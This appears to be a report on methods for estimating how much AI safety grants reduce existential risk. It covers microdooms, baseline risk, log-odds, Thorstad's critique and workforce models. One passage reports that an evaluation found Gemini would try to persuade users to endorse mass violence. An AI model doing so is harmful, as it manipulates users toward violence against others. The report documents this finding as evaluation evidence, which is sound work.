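# Converting a Research Grant's Outputs into Units of AI Existential Risk Reduced

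## The step from a grant's outputs to risk reduced

Converting a research grant's outputs into risk reduced means estimating how much a paper, a software tool or a trained researcher lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Such a catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work, which closed in January 2026, describes two routes to large-scale harm: malicious people could misuse advanced AI systems, or humanity could lose control of powerful systems designed to act on their own.

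Philanthropists spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on reducing existential risk from AI. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend grants for this work, but had low confidence in the figure, which took twenty minutes to produce. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it gave $157 million to technical AI safety alone in 2025, across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024.

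Grants pay for research papers and policy reports, software such as tests of what a model can be made to do, and training for people who then join the field. The training can matter a good deal. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme for new safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

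### The grant model

A simple model of a grant's value has four factors:

**value = probability of delivery × share due to the grant × conversion factor × amount of output**

The probability of delivery is the chance that the promised work appears. The share due to the grant is the part of the work that would not have existed without the money. The conversion factor is the amount of risk reduction credited to one unit of output, such as one paper or one year of a researcher's time. If a grant has several kinds of output, its value is the sum of the results from doing this multiplication separately for each kind.

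Suppose an applicant has an 80% chance of finishing two papers and a 50% chance of finding the money elsewhere if this funder declines. The grant's expected contribution is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8 of a paper. Only the conversion factor turns this figure into a change in the probability of catastrophe.

Funders can use experience to correct their estimates of the other terms. A funder with 200 past grants can count how many delivered. The share due to the grant is harder to estimate, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, suggests comparing the later careers of fellows who just cleared a programme's bar for acceptance with those of applicants who just missed it. If a result needed two funders, each can truthfully claim that it would not have happened without them, but adding their claims together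 counts the result twice. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, solve this in principle. Sempere's rough substitute is to reduce an estimate in proportion to the number of people the result required.

There is no record of observed outcomes to support the conversion factor. A malaria charity can look at malaria rates in the places where it worked, but nobody has observed an existential catastrophe from AI, so nobody can compare how often one happens with and without a given piece of research. Sempere reviews ten ways of estimating the value of work on existential risk and classes randomised trials as impossible, because an experimenter would have to start up several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each.

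Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will not settle whether a grant reduced the risk either. A catastrophe may leave nobody to assess the grant, and the absence of one is almost no evidence that the grant worked. Suppose a grant lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9994%. The probability of no catastrophe is 0.900006 if the grant worked and 0.9 if it did nothing, so the absence of a catastrophe favours the view that the grant worked by only about 1.000007 to 1.

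An evaluator can instead measure things that are easier to count, such as citations, meetings with officials or laws passed. Sempere recommends estimating intermediate outputs of this kind, in the hope that they scale roughly in line with the final effect. But this helps only while every grant produces the same thing. To choose between ten good papers and one amended bill, a funder needs an exchange rate between them, which again requires estimating how much risk each reduces.

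The conversion factor may also be negative. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation in AI, includes in its *Assessment Criteria* a question about whether a project might contribute to the development of more dangerous systems. A paper that did so would have a negative factor, and increasing the chance that the grant produced it would make the grant worse.

### Units and a running example

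Two units of risk reduction are in common use. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points of probability, or 1 in 10,000. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. One basis point is 100 microdooms. Both units measure the absolute fall in probability, whatever the initial risk, so a fall from 10% to 9.9994% is 6 microdooms, or 0.06 basis points.

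This report uses one hypothetical grant to compare the methods. The grant is a realistic size, since Coefficient Giving typically prefers to give between $200,000 and $2 million a year when it funds an AI governance project for the first time.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost | $300,000 |
| Work paid for | two researchers for one year (2 researcher-years) |
| Paper | 1 |
| Open-source evaluation tool | 1 |
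| Trainee | 1, who then works four years in the field (4 researcher-years) |
| Total research time | 6 researcher-years |
| Probability of delivery | 1 |
| Share due to the grant | 1 |

An evaluator has to enter the outputs into the formula either as six researcher-years or as one paper, one tool and one trainee's four years of work. Adding the paper and the tool to the six researcher-years would count them twice, because the two paid researchers spent their year making them.

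Setting delivery and share to 1 is generous, because real projects fail, the trainee might have entered the field anyway, and somebody else will pay four years of salary. The assumption is there so that only the conversion factor varies. If both probabilities were one half, the grant's value would fall by a factor of four, but the conversion factor can vary far more than that. The grant is worth 6 microdooms at one microdoom per researcher-year, and 0.006 at a thousandth of that rate. Both rates are made up for illustration, and a funder could not tell from a delivery record which was closer.

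### What funders say they do

Most funders that publish their methods describe using judgement guided by criteria. Coefficient Giving evaluates AI governance applications "holistically". Its criteria include the applicant's theory of change (how the work would reduce the risk), track record, strategic judgement and awareness of what could go wrong, along with the project's scale and cost-effectiveness. It uses "cost-effectiveness" to mean a reasonable budget for the project's goals and planned activities, not risk reduced per dollar. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers impact, feasibility, neglectedness, risk and cost, also without converting them into an amount of risk reduced. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that its grantmakers hold a broad range of views on which dangers AI poses and when. They agree on looking for a clear theory of change, but will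 fund a project with a vaguer one if they think the project is good enough.

Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes the work similarly. A grantmaker reads the proposal, investigates, often reshapes it with the applicant, and writes a recommendation that senior colleagues can support. Hazell singles out skills such as spotting gaps in the field and judging whether a particular team will succeed with a project.

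Coefficient Giving does quantify impact elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* is in its Global Health & Wellbeing category. Deena Mousa, a programme officer on that side, tells applicants that it assesses grants by their expected impact on health and economic prosperity, and points them to an explanation of how it quantifies impact. A priority-setting team on the global catastrophic risks side also produced rough calculations across several areas. Its staff wrote that the results depended heavily on the assumptions used, and that the organisation had no house view on the probability of doom. Coefficient Giving wound the team down in 2025. The CEO's letter still describes a "marginalist" approach, under which the organisation funds whatever clears its cost-effectiveness bar, but it also says that Coefficient Giving has no single theory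 of change for making AI go well. A bar expressed in units of risk would seem to need at least a few such theories as inputs.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, has described how it scores applications. A lead evaluator scores each one from −5 to +5, other managers may add their scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which was 2.9 when the fund described the system. A grant that scores 4 on this scale is not necessarily twice as valuable as one that scores 2.

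The Survival and Flourishing Fund goes further by having its recommenders draw a curve for each applicant showing the value of giving it various amounts of money. Software then turns the curves into grant sizes. The curves show relative value and have no unit of risk. The method also depends on recommenders drawing curves that match their views, and in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender from that year's round reports that some colleagues' curves clearly did not. One experienced recommender had initially drawn every applicant's curve so that extra money became worthless at $1.7 million, and changed some of them after a challenge. A recommender who thought these curves might be their own replied that the curves had made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism as a whole. The organisation that runs the fund disputed several points about workload and software, but did not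 defend the curves.

The harshest published account of the field's methods is a June 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post by the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had just run out of money. The author concluded from the group's dealings with five major funders that funders apply no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. Open Philanthropy's rejection letter mentioned "counterfactual impact" and an "especially high bar" but didn't score the impact or say how high the bar was. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, gave even less detail, although its website promises donors quantitative predictions about the key outcomes of the grants it recommends. The author had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where written rubrics awarded a set number of points for each measurable result, and wanted AI safety funders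 to do the same.

The funders' replies are better evidence of what they calculate in private than their rejection letters or the account of a rejected applicant, who is not neutral. All five funders saw a draft of the post a week before publication. Several corrected facts, but none produced a set of scoring criteria. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that his fund had no formalised criteria because no functional fund anywhere has them. That was too strong, since the post linked to several foundations' rubrics. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would game any published target, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Commenters added that assessing a new grantmaker takes up existing grantmakers' time, and that few qualified people want to do the job full-time.

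A grant manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested to the author that funders compare projects by microdooms averted per dollar. Asked about it again in 2025, the manager had come to think that correct cost-effectiveness estimates were very difficult to make, so that funders "mostly just have to make best guess qualitative judgements", and believed this to be the standard view among grantmakers. The author replied that a funder who can't estimate even the order of magnitude knows too little to choose between individual grants, and might as well fund every plausible project in the best category. That goes too far, because a person can often tell which of two similar papers is better without knowing how either affects the probability of catastrophe. The argument is stronger when the choice is between a paper and a lobbying campaign. Rubrics would not help with that choice because,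 as Sempere argues, a project that scores twice as high on a checklist is not necessarily twice as valuable.

A newer account, Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), describes five grants totalling a little over $1.1 million but does not convert their results into risk reduced. Instead, it justifies each grant by a gap in the field. It says that regulators lack the means to test AI models for the right risks, and that the institutions that would use the tests are politically fragile or duplicate one another's work. The largest grant, $500,000, went to a team at the research organisation FAR.AI. An earlier FAR.AI evaluation had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A $63,000 grant went to the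 EvalEval Coalition. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted the coalition's standard format for evaluation results.

Both successes are useful evidence about a grantee, and better than most applications contain. They came before the grants, though, so they help indicate how likely the new work is to be delivered and used. Founders Pledge gives no figure for how much any of the five grants reduces the risk of catastrophe. The Gemini result is a measured change in the behaviour of a widely used model, but even that would need a further argument to connect it to the probability of an existential catastrophe.

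Writers who attempt that argument have mostly used one of three methods. In a top-down estimate, they assume that the whole AI safety field has some effect on the risk and divide that effect among the field's workers or dollars. In a pathway estimate, they start with a single output and multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead from it to an averted catastrophe. In the relative-value method, they collect people's judgements of how many times as valuable one output is as another, then guess the absolute risk reduction of only one item, the anchor, to convert the rest into basis points.

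## Choose and define the unit of risk

An evaluator who reports 6 microdooms still needs to specify which event became less likely and over what period. Otherwise, two people can give the same figure for a grant and mean effects that differ a hundredfold.

### Absolute and relative reductions

A "20% reduction in risk" can mean two things, as Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out. A relative reduction of 20% takes a risk of 10% down to 8%. An absolute reduction of 20 percentage points takes a risk of 30% down to 10%. The baseline risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe without the grant, converts one into the other:

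**absolute reduction = baseline risk × relative reduction**

Microdooms and basis points measure absolute reductions in risk, but people who judge research often think in relative terms, for instance that a technique would remove 1% of the danger. That 1% equals 38 microdooms if the baseline risk is 0.38%, 300 if it is 3%, and 2,500 if it is 25%. All three baselines are within the range of published forecasts. Two evaluators who agree about what the technique does can report figures that differ by a factor of 66 because they assume different baselines.

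Absolute reductions are the better unit for a funder because small ones add up. Ten grants worth 6 microdooms each are worth about 60 together, whereas ten successive relative cuts of 10% leave 35% of the original risk. People can also compare two grants in microdooms without agreeing on whether the future will hold 10^20 people or 10^40.

A large figure may reflect either a high opinion of the work or a gloomy view of AI, and a reader can't tell which unless the evaluator also gives the baseline risk.

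### Log-odds

Some people who think about AI risk prefer to measure it in log-odds, because that unit depends less on how pessimistic the evaluator is. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). In 2022, an essay on the forum LessWrong proposed judging projects by how much they raise the log-odds of humanity's survival, which its author thought very unlikely. By this measure, doubling a tiny chance of survival counts as substantial progress, even though the absolute change is tiny.

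Suppose an optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a pessimist puts it at 99%. Researchers then solve a problem that both consider central, and their estimates fall to 10% and 98%. The research is worth 100,000 microdooms to the optimist and 10,000 to the pessimist. The relative reductions in risk are further apart, at 50% and 1%. But the odds of catastrophe have fallen by a factor of 2.25 for the optimist and 2.02 for the pessimist, so the two nearly agree when the reduction is measured in log-odds.

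In one simple model, an optimist and a pessimist would agree exactly on how much a project adds to the log-odds of survival. Humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) ends up above some threshold. The two disagree only about the threshold, which the pessimist thinks is higher. Nobody knows how good the research will be, so the model assumes its quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. The log-odds of survival then equal the average quality minus the threshold, divided by a measure of the curve's spread. A project that raises the average by a fixed amount therefore adds the same log-odds wherever the threshold is.

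To get back to probability, an evaluator can use the approximation

**Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × Δ(log-odds)**

which holds for small changes, because the slope of ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)). A shift of 0.01 in log-odds, which changes the odds by about 1%, is worth about 25 basis points when p is 50% and about 1 basis point when p is 1%.

| Baseline risk | 1% relative cut, in microdooms | Fall of 0.01 in log-odds, in microdooms |
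|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38 | 38 |
| 3% | 300 | 291 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 99 |

Below a baseline risk of about 10%, the two columns are close, so log-odds add little to a relative reduction. At a baseline of 99%, they differ by a factor of 100. A 1% relative reduction from that baseline would almost double the chance of survival, from 1% to 1.99%, so someone who thinks the risk is that high should be slow to credit any project with a reduction of that size.

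Log-odds make a poor target for a funder, however. A coin flip between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a fixed 0.5% chance. But the coin flip's average log-odds correspond to a fixed chance of only about 0.32%, so a funder who maximised average log-odds would turn it down. The same funder could also have a reason to avoid learning how dangerous the situation is, because news that might move the probability either way can lower the average log-odds. A more sensible approach is to use log-odds when asking people how much a result helps, then convert their answers to absolute probability before comparing grants.

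### What counts as doom

Extinction is the easiest catastrophe to define, and Thorstad's models cover only extinction. But in some AI scenarios, people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition of existential catastrophe includes these scenarios because it covers any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential of intelligent life from Earth. It doesn't specify how much destruction counts as drastic.

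In 2021, a researcher asking the Effective Altruism Forum how much a basis point of existential risk reduction was worth defined an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently holds the value of the future below 50% of what it could otherwise have been. An earlier version of the definition set the threshold at 90%.

The choice of unit can change a grant's score severalfold. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an evaluator gives a 2% probability to extinction, 6% to an AI takeover that leaves some people alive in a nearly worthless future, and 4% to a permanent dictatorship under which humanity achieves 40% of its potential.

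| Definition of doom | Baseline risk | 1% relative cut, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 2% | 200 |
| Loss of nearly all value | 8% | 800 |
| Value held below half of potential | 12% | 1,200 |

The last column assumes that the grant cuts every kind of doom by the same proportion, which few grants would. A tool for detecting deception by AI models could make an AI takeover less likely without reducing the risk from a dictator. It might even help a dictator whose AI systems would otherwise be unreliable.

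Participants in the 2021 discussion raised other problems with the 50% line. One thought it quite plausible that the future will fall short of half its potential anyway, so the ordinary course of events might count as a catastrophe. Another objected that people who agree about what will happen could still disagree about the risk because they value the outcomes differently. The line also groups a future at 49% of its potential with extinction and with futures full of suffering that are worse than extinction. These problems don't matter much to someone who expects nearly every catastrophe to destroy more than 99% of the potential, because a line at 10%, 50% or 90% would then give almost the same probability.

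One participant suggested dropping the line and defining a basis point as one ten-thousandth of the difference in value between a catastrophic future and a near-optimal one. The philosopher William MacAskill has since made a fuller case for this approach. His *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series from the research organisation Forethought, separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, from Flourishing, the value of the future if humanity does avoid one. The expected value of the future is approximately their product.

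Forethought's technical supplement *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets the value of extinction of all life that originated on Earth at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile of the evaluator's own probability distribution over how good the future could be. An existential catastrophe is an event that all but guarantees a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The hypothetical dictatorship above would not qualify, so preventing it would count as an improvement in Flourishing.

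In MacAskill's illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. Removing all existential risk would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all existential risk.

On these numbers, a microdoom averted is worth a tenth of a millionth of the best feasible future, so 6 microdooms are worth 0.6 millionths. This value should arguably be discounted further, because a world that needed saving is probably badly run. The supplement's example has two equally likely worlds, a well-run one with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, and a badly run one with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world.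 The expected Flourishing of the future they saved is then 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% an evaluator would have assumed.

This scale is closer to what a funder ultimately cares about, but it requires an estimate of Flourishing, which Forethought thinks could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 50%. If two grants both work only by preventing an AI takeover, the estimate multiplies their results equally and doesn't change their ranking. It matters when a funder compares one of them with, say, work on the legal treatment of digital minds, which could improve the future without making survival more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, shows that an exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, with little in between. A funder who doubts that futures divide this way can keep the microdoom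 for grants against catastrophe and separately value improvements to futures in which we survive.

### Risk this century or risk in total

The definition of a microdoom has no end date, so it seems to refer to the risk over all future time. Forecasts of AI risk usually stop at a date such as 2100. These two risks can be very different. If the risk per period is r, the cumulative risk over N periods is 1 − (1 − r)^N, so a risk of 20% per century becomes 67% over five centuries.

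Thorstad argues that several well-known calculations don't account for this difference. Bostrom imagined an Earth that supports a billion people for another billion years, enough for 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, has an expected value of at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct if 10^−8 is the fall in cumulative risk. But a billion years is ten million centuries, and for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, a constant risk per century must be no higher than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 because of a small arithmetic error.) Many people who make such calculations put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, around a hundred thousand times higher. On Thorstad's reading, the reduction that Bostrom presents as tiny would require an enormous fall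 in the risk of each century, including centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

A grant that lowers this century's risk lowers total risk by the same amount multiplied by q, the probability that humanity survives all later centuries given that it survives this one. If the danger ends with this century, q is close to 1, and a reduction of 6 microdooms this century lowers total risk by about 6 microdooms. If another 21 centuries with a 20% risk each follow before the danger ends, q is about 0.009, and the same grant lowers total risk by less than 0.06 microdooms.

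A commenter on the post that defined the microdoom pointed out that two people can agree on how far AI safety work lowers the risk over a given period and still differ a hundredfold in microdooms, because one of them expects the dangerous period to be a hundred times shorter. The ratio of their microdoom estimates depends on q and generally won't match the ratio of the two lengths, but the example above shows that a hundredfold gap is easy to produce.

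The value of reducing risk this century also depends on the risk in later centuries. Thorstad reworks a 2017 model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in which $250 billion of biosecurity spending cuts biological risk by 1%, and humanity otherwise lasts a million years. At the model's highest estimate of risk, 0.02 biological catastrophes expected per century, saving a year of human life costs 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% in every century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending lowers biological risk in this century only, it rises to $250, 2,000 times the original estimate.

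By the same mathematics, a relative reduction in risk has the same value at any baseline, unlike an absolute reduction. If the risk is r in every century, lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount f adds f/r centuries to humanity's expected future. A 1% relative cut makes f equal to 0.01r, so it adds a hundredth of a century, or one year, whatever r is. The 38, 300 and 2,500 microdooms calculated earlier would therefore all be worth one year if their baselines were permanent risks per century. At a higher baseline, the same relative cut averts more microdooms, but each adds less time because humanity's expected future is shorter.

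The usual way to avoid this result is to assume what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. On that view q is large, a cut in this century's risk is nearly a cut in total risk, and a higher baseline does make the work more valuable. Thorstad thinks that anyone who starts from a high risk today needs this hypothesis to give reducing it astronomical value, and doubts that it is true. One generation at a one-in-ten risk runs about as much risk as 100,000 generations at one in a million each. Every later generation would have to keep the risk low, though each would bear only a small part of the harm if it failed.

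Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, answered Thorstad in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agreed that humanity must lower the risk and keep it low. But he argued that Bostrom's calculation needs only a small chance, say one in a million, that the risk eventually falls low enough, and that the work being evaluated doesn't have to cause that fall. The nautilus family has survived for some 500 million years, so very low rates of extinction do occur in nature. Ord put the chance much higher than one in a million. Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether leading longtermists had replied. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed to a similar response by Carl Shulman, and added that a very large future population is not vanishingly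 unlikely either.

Ord's reply defends the value of reducing risk well, at least for people who accept that a small chance of a vast future can dominate the calculation, but it does not make the two periods interchangeable. If q were one in a million, a grant that reduced risk this century by 6 microdooms would lower total risk by 6 millionths of a microdoom. To use one figure for both, an evaluator has to believe that lasting safety is likely after this century. That may be reasonable if the main danger comes from a single transition to AI systems more capable than people, but it is much less reasonable if every later generation of systems brings a similar danger.

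Measuring risk only up to an end date avoids most of the trouble. In Forethought's model, the near-term period ends in 2100, and present actions are assumed not to change the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how a funder ranks grants. But with this end date, a project that only delayed a catastrophe from 2095 to 2105 would receive full credit. An evaluator should count a delay as a reduction in risk only if people are likely to use the extra time to make the catastrophe less likely.

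### Stating the unit

A complete statement fits into one sentence:

> Compared with [what happens without the grant], the grant lowers the probability of [catastrophe, with its cause and threshold] between [start date] and [end date] from [baseline] to [new probability], an absolute reduction of [number] microdooms.

For the running example, with a 10% baseline and the made-up rate of one microdoom per researcher-year, it reads:

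> If nobody does the work, there is a 10% probability that, between 2027 and 2100, AI causes human extinction or permanently holds the future below half of its potential. The $300,000 grant lowers that probability to 9.9994%, an absolute reduction of 6 in a million, or 6 microdooms.

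## Divide the whole field's effect among its workers or dollars

Top-down estimates divide the field's total effect among its workers, years of work or dollars. For the running example, published estimates of this kind range from about 0.1 to more than 300 microdooms.

Part of that spread comes from confusing the average effect with the marginal effect. The average effect is the field's total effect divided by the number of people in it, while the marginal effect is the change in the total when one more person joins. A funder needs the marginal effect, because everybody else will be working whether or not the grant goes ahead. If people take the most promising problems first, the marginal effect is smaller than the average, by a factor of six or seven in one of the models below.

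### Effect per career

The 2023 post that defined the microdoom gave three simple models of what an extra career is worth. One has logarithmic returns, so every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. Its inputs are N, the current number of workers; N*, an ideal number; and A, the absolute reduction in risk that the ideal workforce would achieve compared with nobody working on the problem.

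Suppose N workers lower the risk by A × ln(N)/ln(N*), which equals A once the field reaches its ideal size. Subtracting the value for N workers from the value for N + 1 gives the effect of one more:

**ΔR = A × ln((N + 1)/N) / ln(N*)**

The post set A at 20 percentage points, N at 350 and N* at 100,000. The result is 0.2 × 0.00285 / 11.5, or just under 50 microdooms per career (the post gives 49).

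The field has grown since then. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites a September 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff at 113 organisations. With N at 1,100, the same formula gives 16 microdooms, so an evaluator who reuses the 49 today overstates the model's result threefold. The technical side was growing by about 21% a year, and at that pace the value of an extra career falls by about 17% a year even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

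The ideal size, N*, has little effect on the answer. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the original figure only from 50 to 35. The answer is proportional to A, though, and the post simply assumed A's value. The curve is also odd at the start, where the first ten workers remove 4 percentage points of risk, as much as the 90,000 who take the field from 10,000 people to 100,000.

A second model in the post has no diminishing returns. If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, each newcomer reduces it by 0.1/9,650, or about 10 microdooms.

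The third model divides an assumed 10-percentage-point reduction in risk among the 350 people working in the field in 2023. It assumes that their contributions followed a Pareto distribution in which the top 10% of people account for 90% of the effect. The mean is 0.1/350, or 286 microdooms per worker. The top 35 workers average about 2,570 and the other 315 about 32. In the post's calculation, the median worker averts 31 microdooms and a worker at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is still less than the mean.

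The 286 is an average, and a funder shouldn't use it as the value of one more researcher. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 workers removed 10.2 percentage points of risk, or an average of 291 microdooms each, which is almost the same total as in the Pareto model. Yet the next worker adds only 50. The average in this model is ln(N) times the marginal effect, which is 5.9 times with 350 workers and 7 times with 1,100. So the gap between the post's 286 and its 49 doesn't reflect any disagreement about how useful AI safety research is.

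The uneven distribution does matter for choosing grants. A funder who can tell which applicants belong in the top tenth should use different figures for different careers. Otherwise, the funder should use the mean of the marginal effect and expect most grants to achieve far less than that.

Applying these models to the running example requires assuming a career length, which the post doesn't specify. If a career lasts five years, the grant's six researcher-years are 1.2 careers. They avert about 60 microdooms with the old headcount, 19 with the newer one, 12 in the linear model and 343 with the Pareto mean. With 30-year careers, all of these would be a sixth as large.

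They also require a baseline risk above 20%. The previous section defined the running example's unit using a 10% baseline, and no workforce can reduce a 10% risk by 20 percentage points. If a field of ideal size would halve a 10% risk, A is 5 percentage points, and the grant's value with 1,100 workers falls from 19 microdooms to 4.7.

### Effect per doubling of research

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know whether to work on AI safety or earn money and donate it. The calculator that came out of this question measures the field in quality-adjusted research years, which count a beginner's year for less than an experienced researcher's. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research lowers the remaining risk by 5%.

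A student graduating in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years before the calculator's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The first two years count as 0.3 quality-adjusted years each and the remaining 1.6 count as 0.7 each, for a total of about 1.7. The whole field's total is roughly 15,000 quality-adjusted years, which presumably includes future work, since 1,100 people would need almost 14 years to produce that much.

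| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.7 years added to 15,000 | 0.0113% more research |
| Divide by ln 2 | 0.000164 of a doubling |
| Multiply by 5% per doubling | relative reduction of 0.00082% |
| Multiply by the 0.75% baseline risk | 0.061 microdooms |
| Multiply by 30%, the share nobody else would have done | 0.018 microdooms |

The post reports its result in dollars, so the microdooms have to be calculated from its inputs. Working backwards from the dollar result gives a somewhat higher figure, 0.028 microdooms. Hazem values the career at $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's recommended charities, which would save about 2,500 lives at about $5,400 each. In the calculator, about 90 billion present and future people are at stake, and 2,500 expected lives divided by 90 billion is 0.028 microdooms.

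The difference would disappear if the calculator had used 7.5% per doubling instead of the stated 5%. That would also fit another pair of figures in the post, where lowering the rate to 3% cuts the career's value from about $2.5 million a year to $1 million. This is a 60% drop, whereas starting from 5% would have given a 40% drop. At either 5% or 7.5%, the career is worth a few hundredths of a microdoom, over a thousand times less than in the 2023 post.

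The baseline contained a much larger error. Hazem attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026, a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 forecast had been 25%, and that even its most optimistic member's estimate was higher than 0.75%. The AGI forecast that the article dated to January 2026 was from January 2023. Hazem had used an AI model to look for sources and couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from. The article stayed as it was, except for a note at the top warning that other numbers were probably wrong too. Hazem now endorses it only as an illustration of what follows from sceptical assumptions.

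Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies every result by 33, so the career's value rises from 0.018 to 0.61 microdooms. If the two paid researchers in the running example are of average productivity and the trainee's four years get the beginner's weights, the grant produces four quality-adjusted years. The 30% factor drops out because the example already assumes that nobody else would have done the work. The grant is then worth 0.14 microdooms at the mistaken baseline of 0.75%, 4.8 at the forecasters' actual 25%, and 1.9 at the example's 10%.

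All logarithmic models reduce to the same short formula when the grant is small compared with the field:

**ΔR ≈ 1.44 × (absolute reduction per doubling) × (work added / total work)**

The 1.44 is 1/ln 2. In the 2023 post, doubling the workforce removes 1.2 percentage points of risk. In Hazem's calculator, a doubling removes 5% of the baseline risk, which is 0.0375 points with the mistaken baseline of 0.75% but 1.25 points with the correct 25%. The two models therefore give nearly the same effect for doubling the field once the baseline is corrected. Their values for a career still differ by a factor of 80, because the 2023 post counts an extra person as 1/350 of the field, while Hazem's calculator assumes a student supplies 1/8,800 of the field's research and credits the student with only 30% of that.

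The choice between the two denominators depends on how long research stays useful. If a paper from 2020 is still useful in 2030, a new paper adds to a large stock of research. If older work becomes useless as AI systems change, the relevant stock is smaller and a new researcher-year is worth more. Dividing by the current headcount is close to assuming that only the present generation's work will count. Cumulative research seems the better denominator for the running example's paper and its evaluation tool, as long as the total excludes work that is already obsolete.

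Almost no evidence supports the 5% rate. It comes from a comment on an earlier forum post suggesting 5% to 10% per doubling, and Hazem says that nobody has measured it.

### Effect per dollar

Dividing by money looks more convenient for a funder, since every grant has a price. Sempere estimated what the AI safety community had achieved and cost so far, using four ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
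| Existential risk removed by the community | 0.01% to 2% |
| People | 300 to 10,000 |
| Average time worked so far | 3 to 7 years |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 |

Multiplying the last three gives the community's total cost, and dividing that cost by the risk removed gives a price per basis point. Sempere's simulation drew values for all four and gave a price between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million.

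The simulation's mean price is about $94 billion per basis point, more than 3,000 times the median, because the price is enormous in draws where the field achieved almost nothing. A funder should instead average the risk removed per dollar, because that quantity adds up across grants. That average is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, so the $300,000 grant is worth 4.1 microdooms, compared with 1.1 at the median price.

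SoGive, which commissioned the estimate, suspected that the community might have removed more risk than Sempere assumed, with fewer people and in much less time, which would make the work look more cost-effective. SoGive also thought the cost per person might be higher, which would make the work look less cost-effective.

Sempere also uses an average, valuing a newcomer in proportion to the community's past achievements without allowing for diminishing returns. Sempere argues that the MATS training programme probably does at least as well as the community average, because it is highly selective for talent and most of the field's impact may come from outliers. This selection could offset some or all of the diminishing returns, but nobody knows how much.

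*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) gives a marginal price. It compares AI safety with research on foods that people could produce if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked the sun. The AI half adapts a model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, with parts by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, and has four steps.

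The calculation starts with a baseline AI risk. Multiplying the total existential risk over the next hundred years, 16% on average, by the share due to AI, 26%, gives 4.2%. A direct estimate of AI risk gives 8%. Giving the first method two thirds of the weight produces a baseline of about 5.4%.

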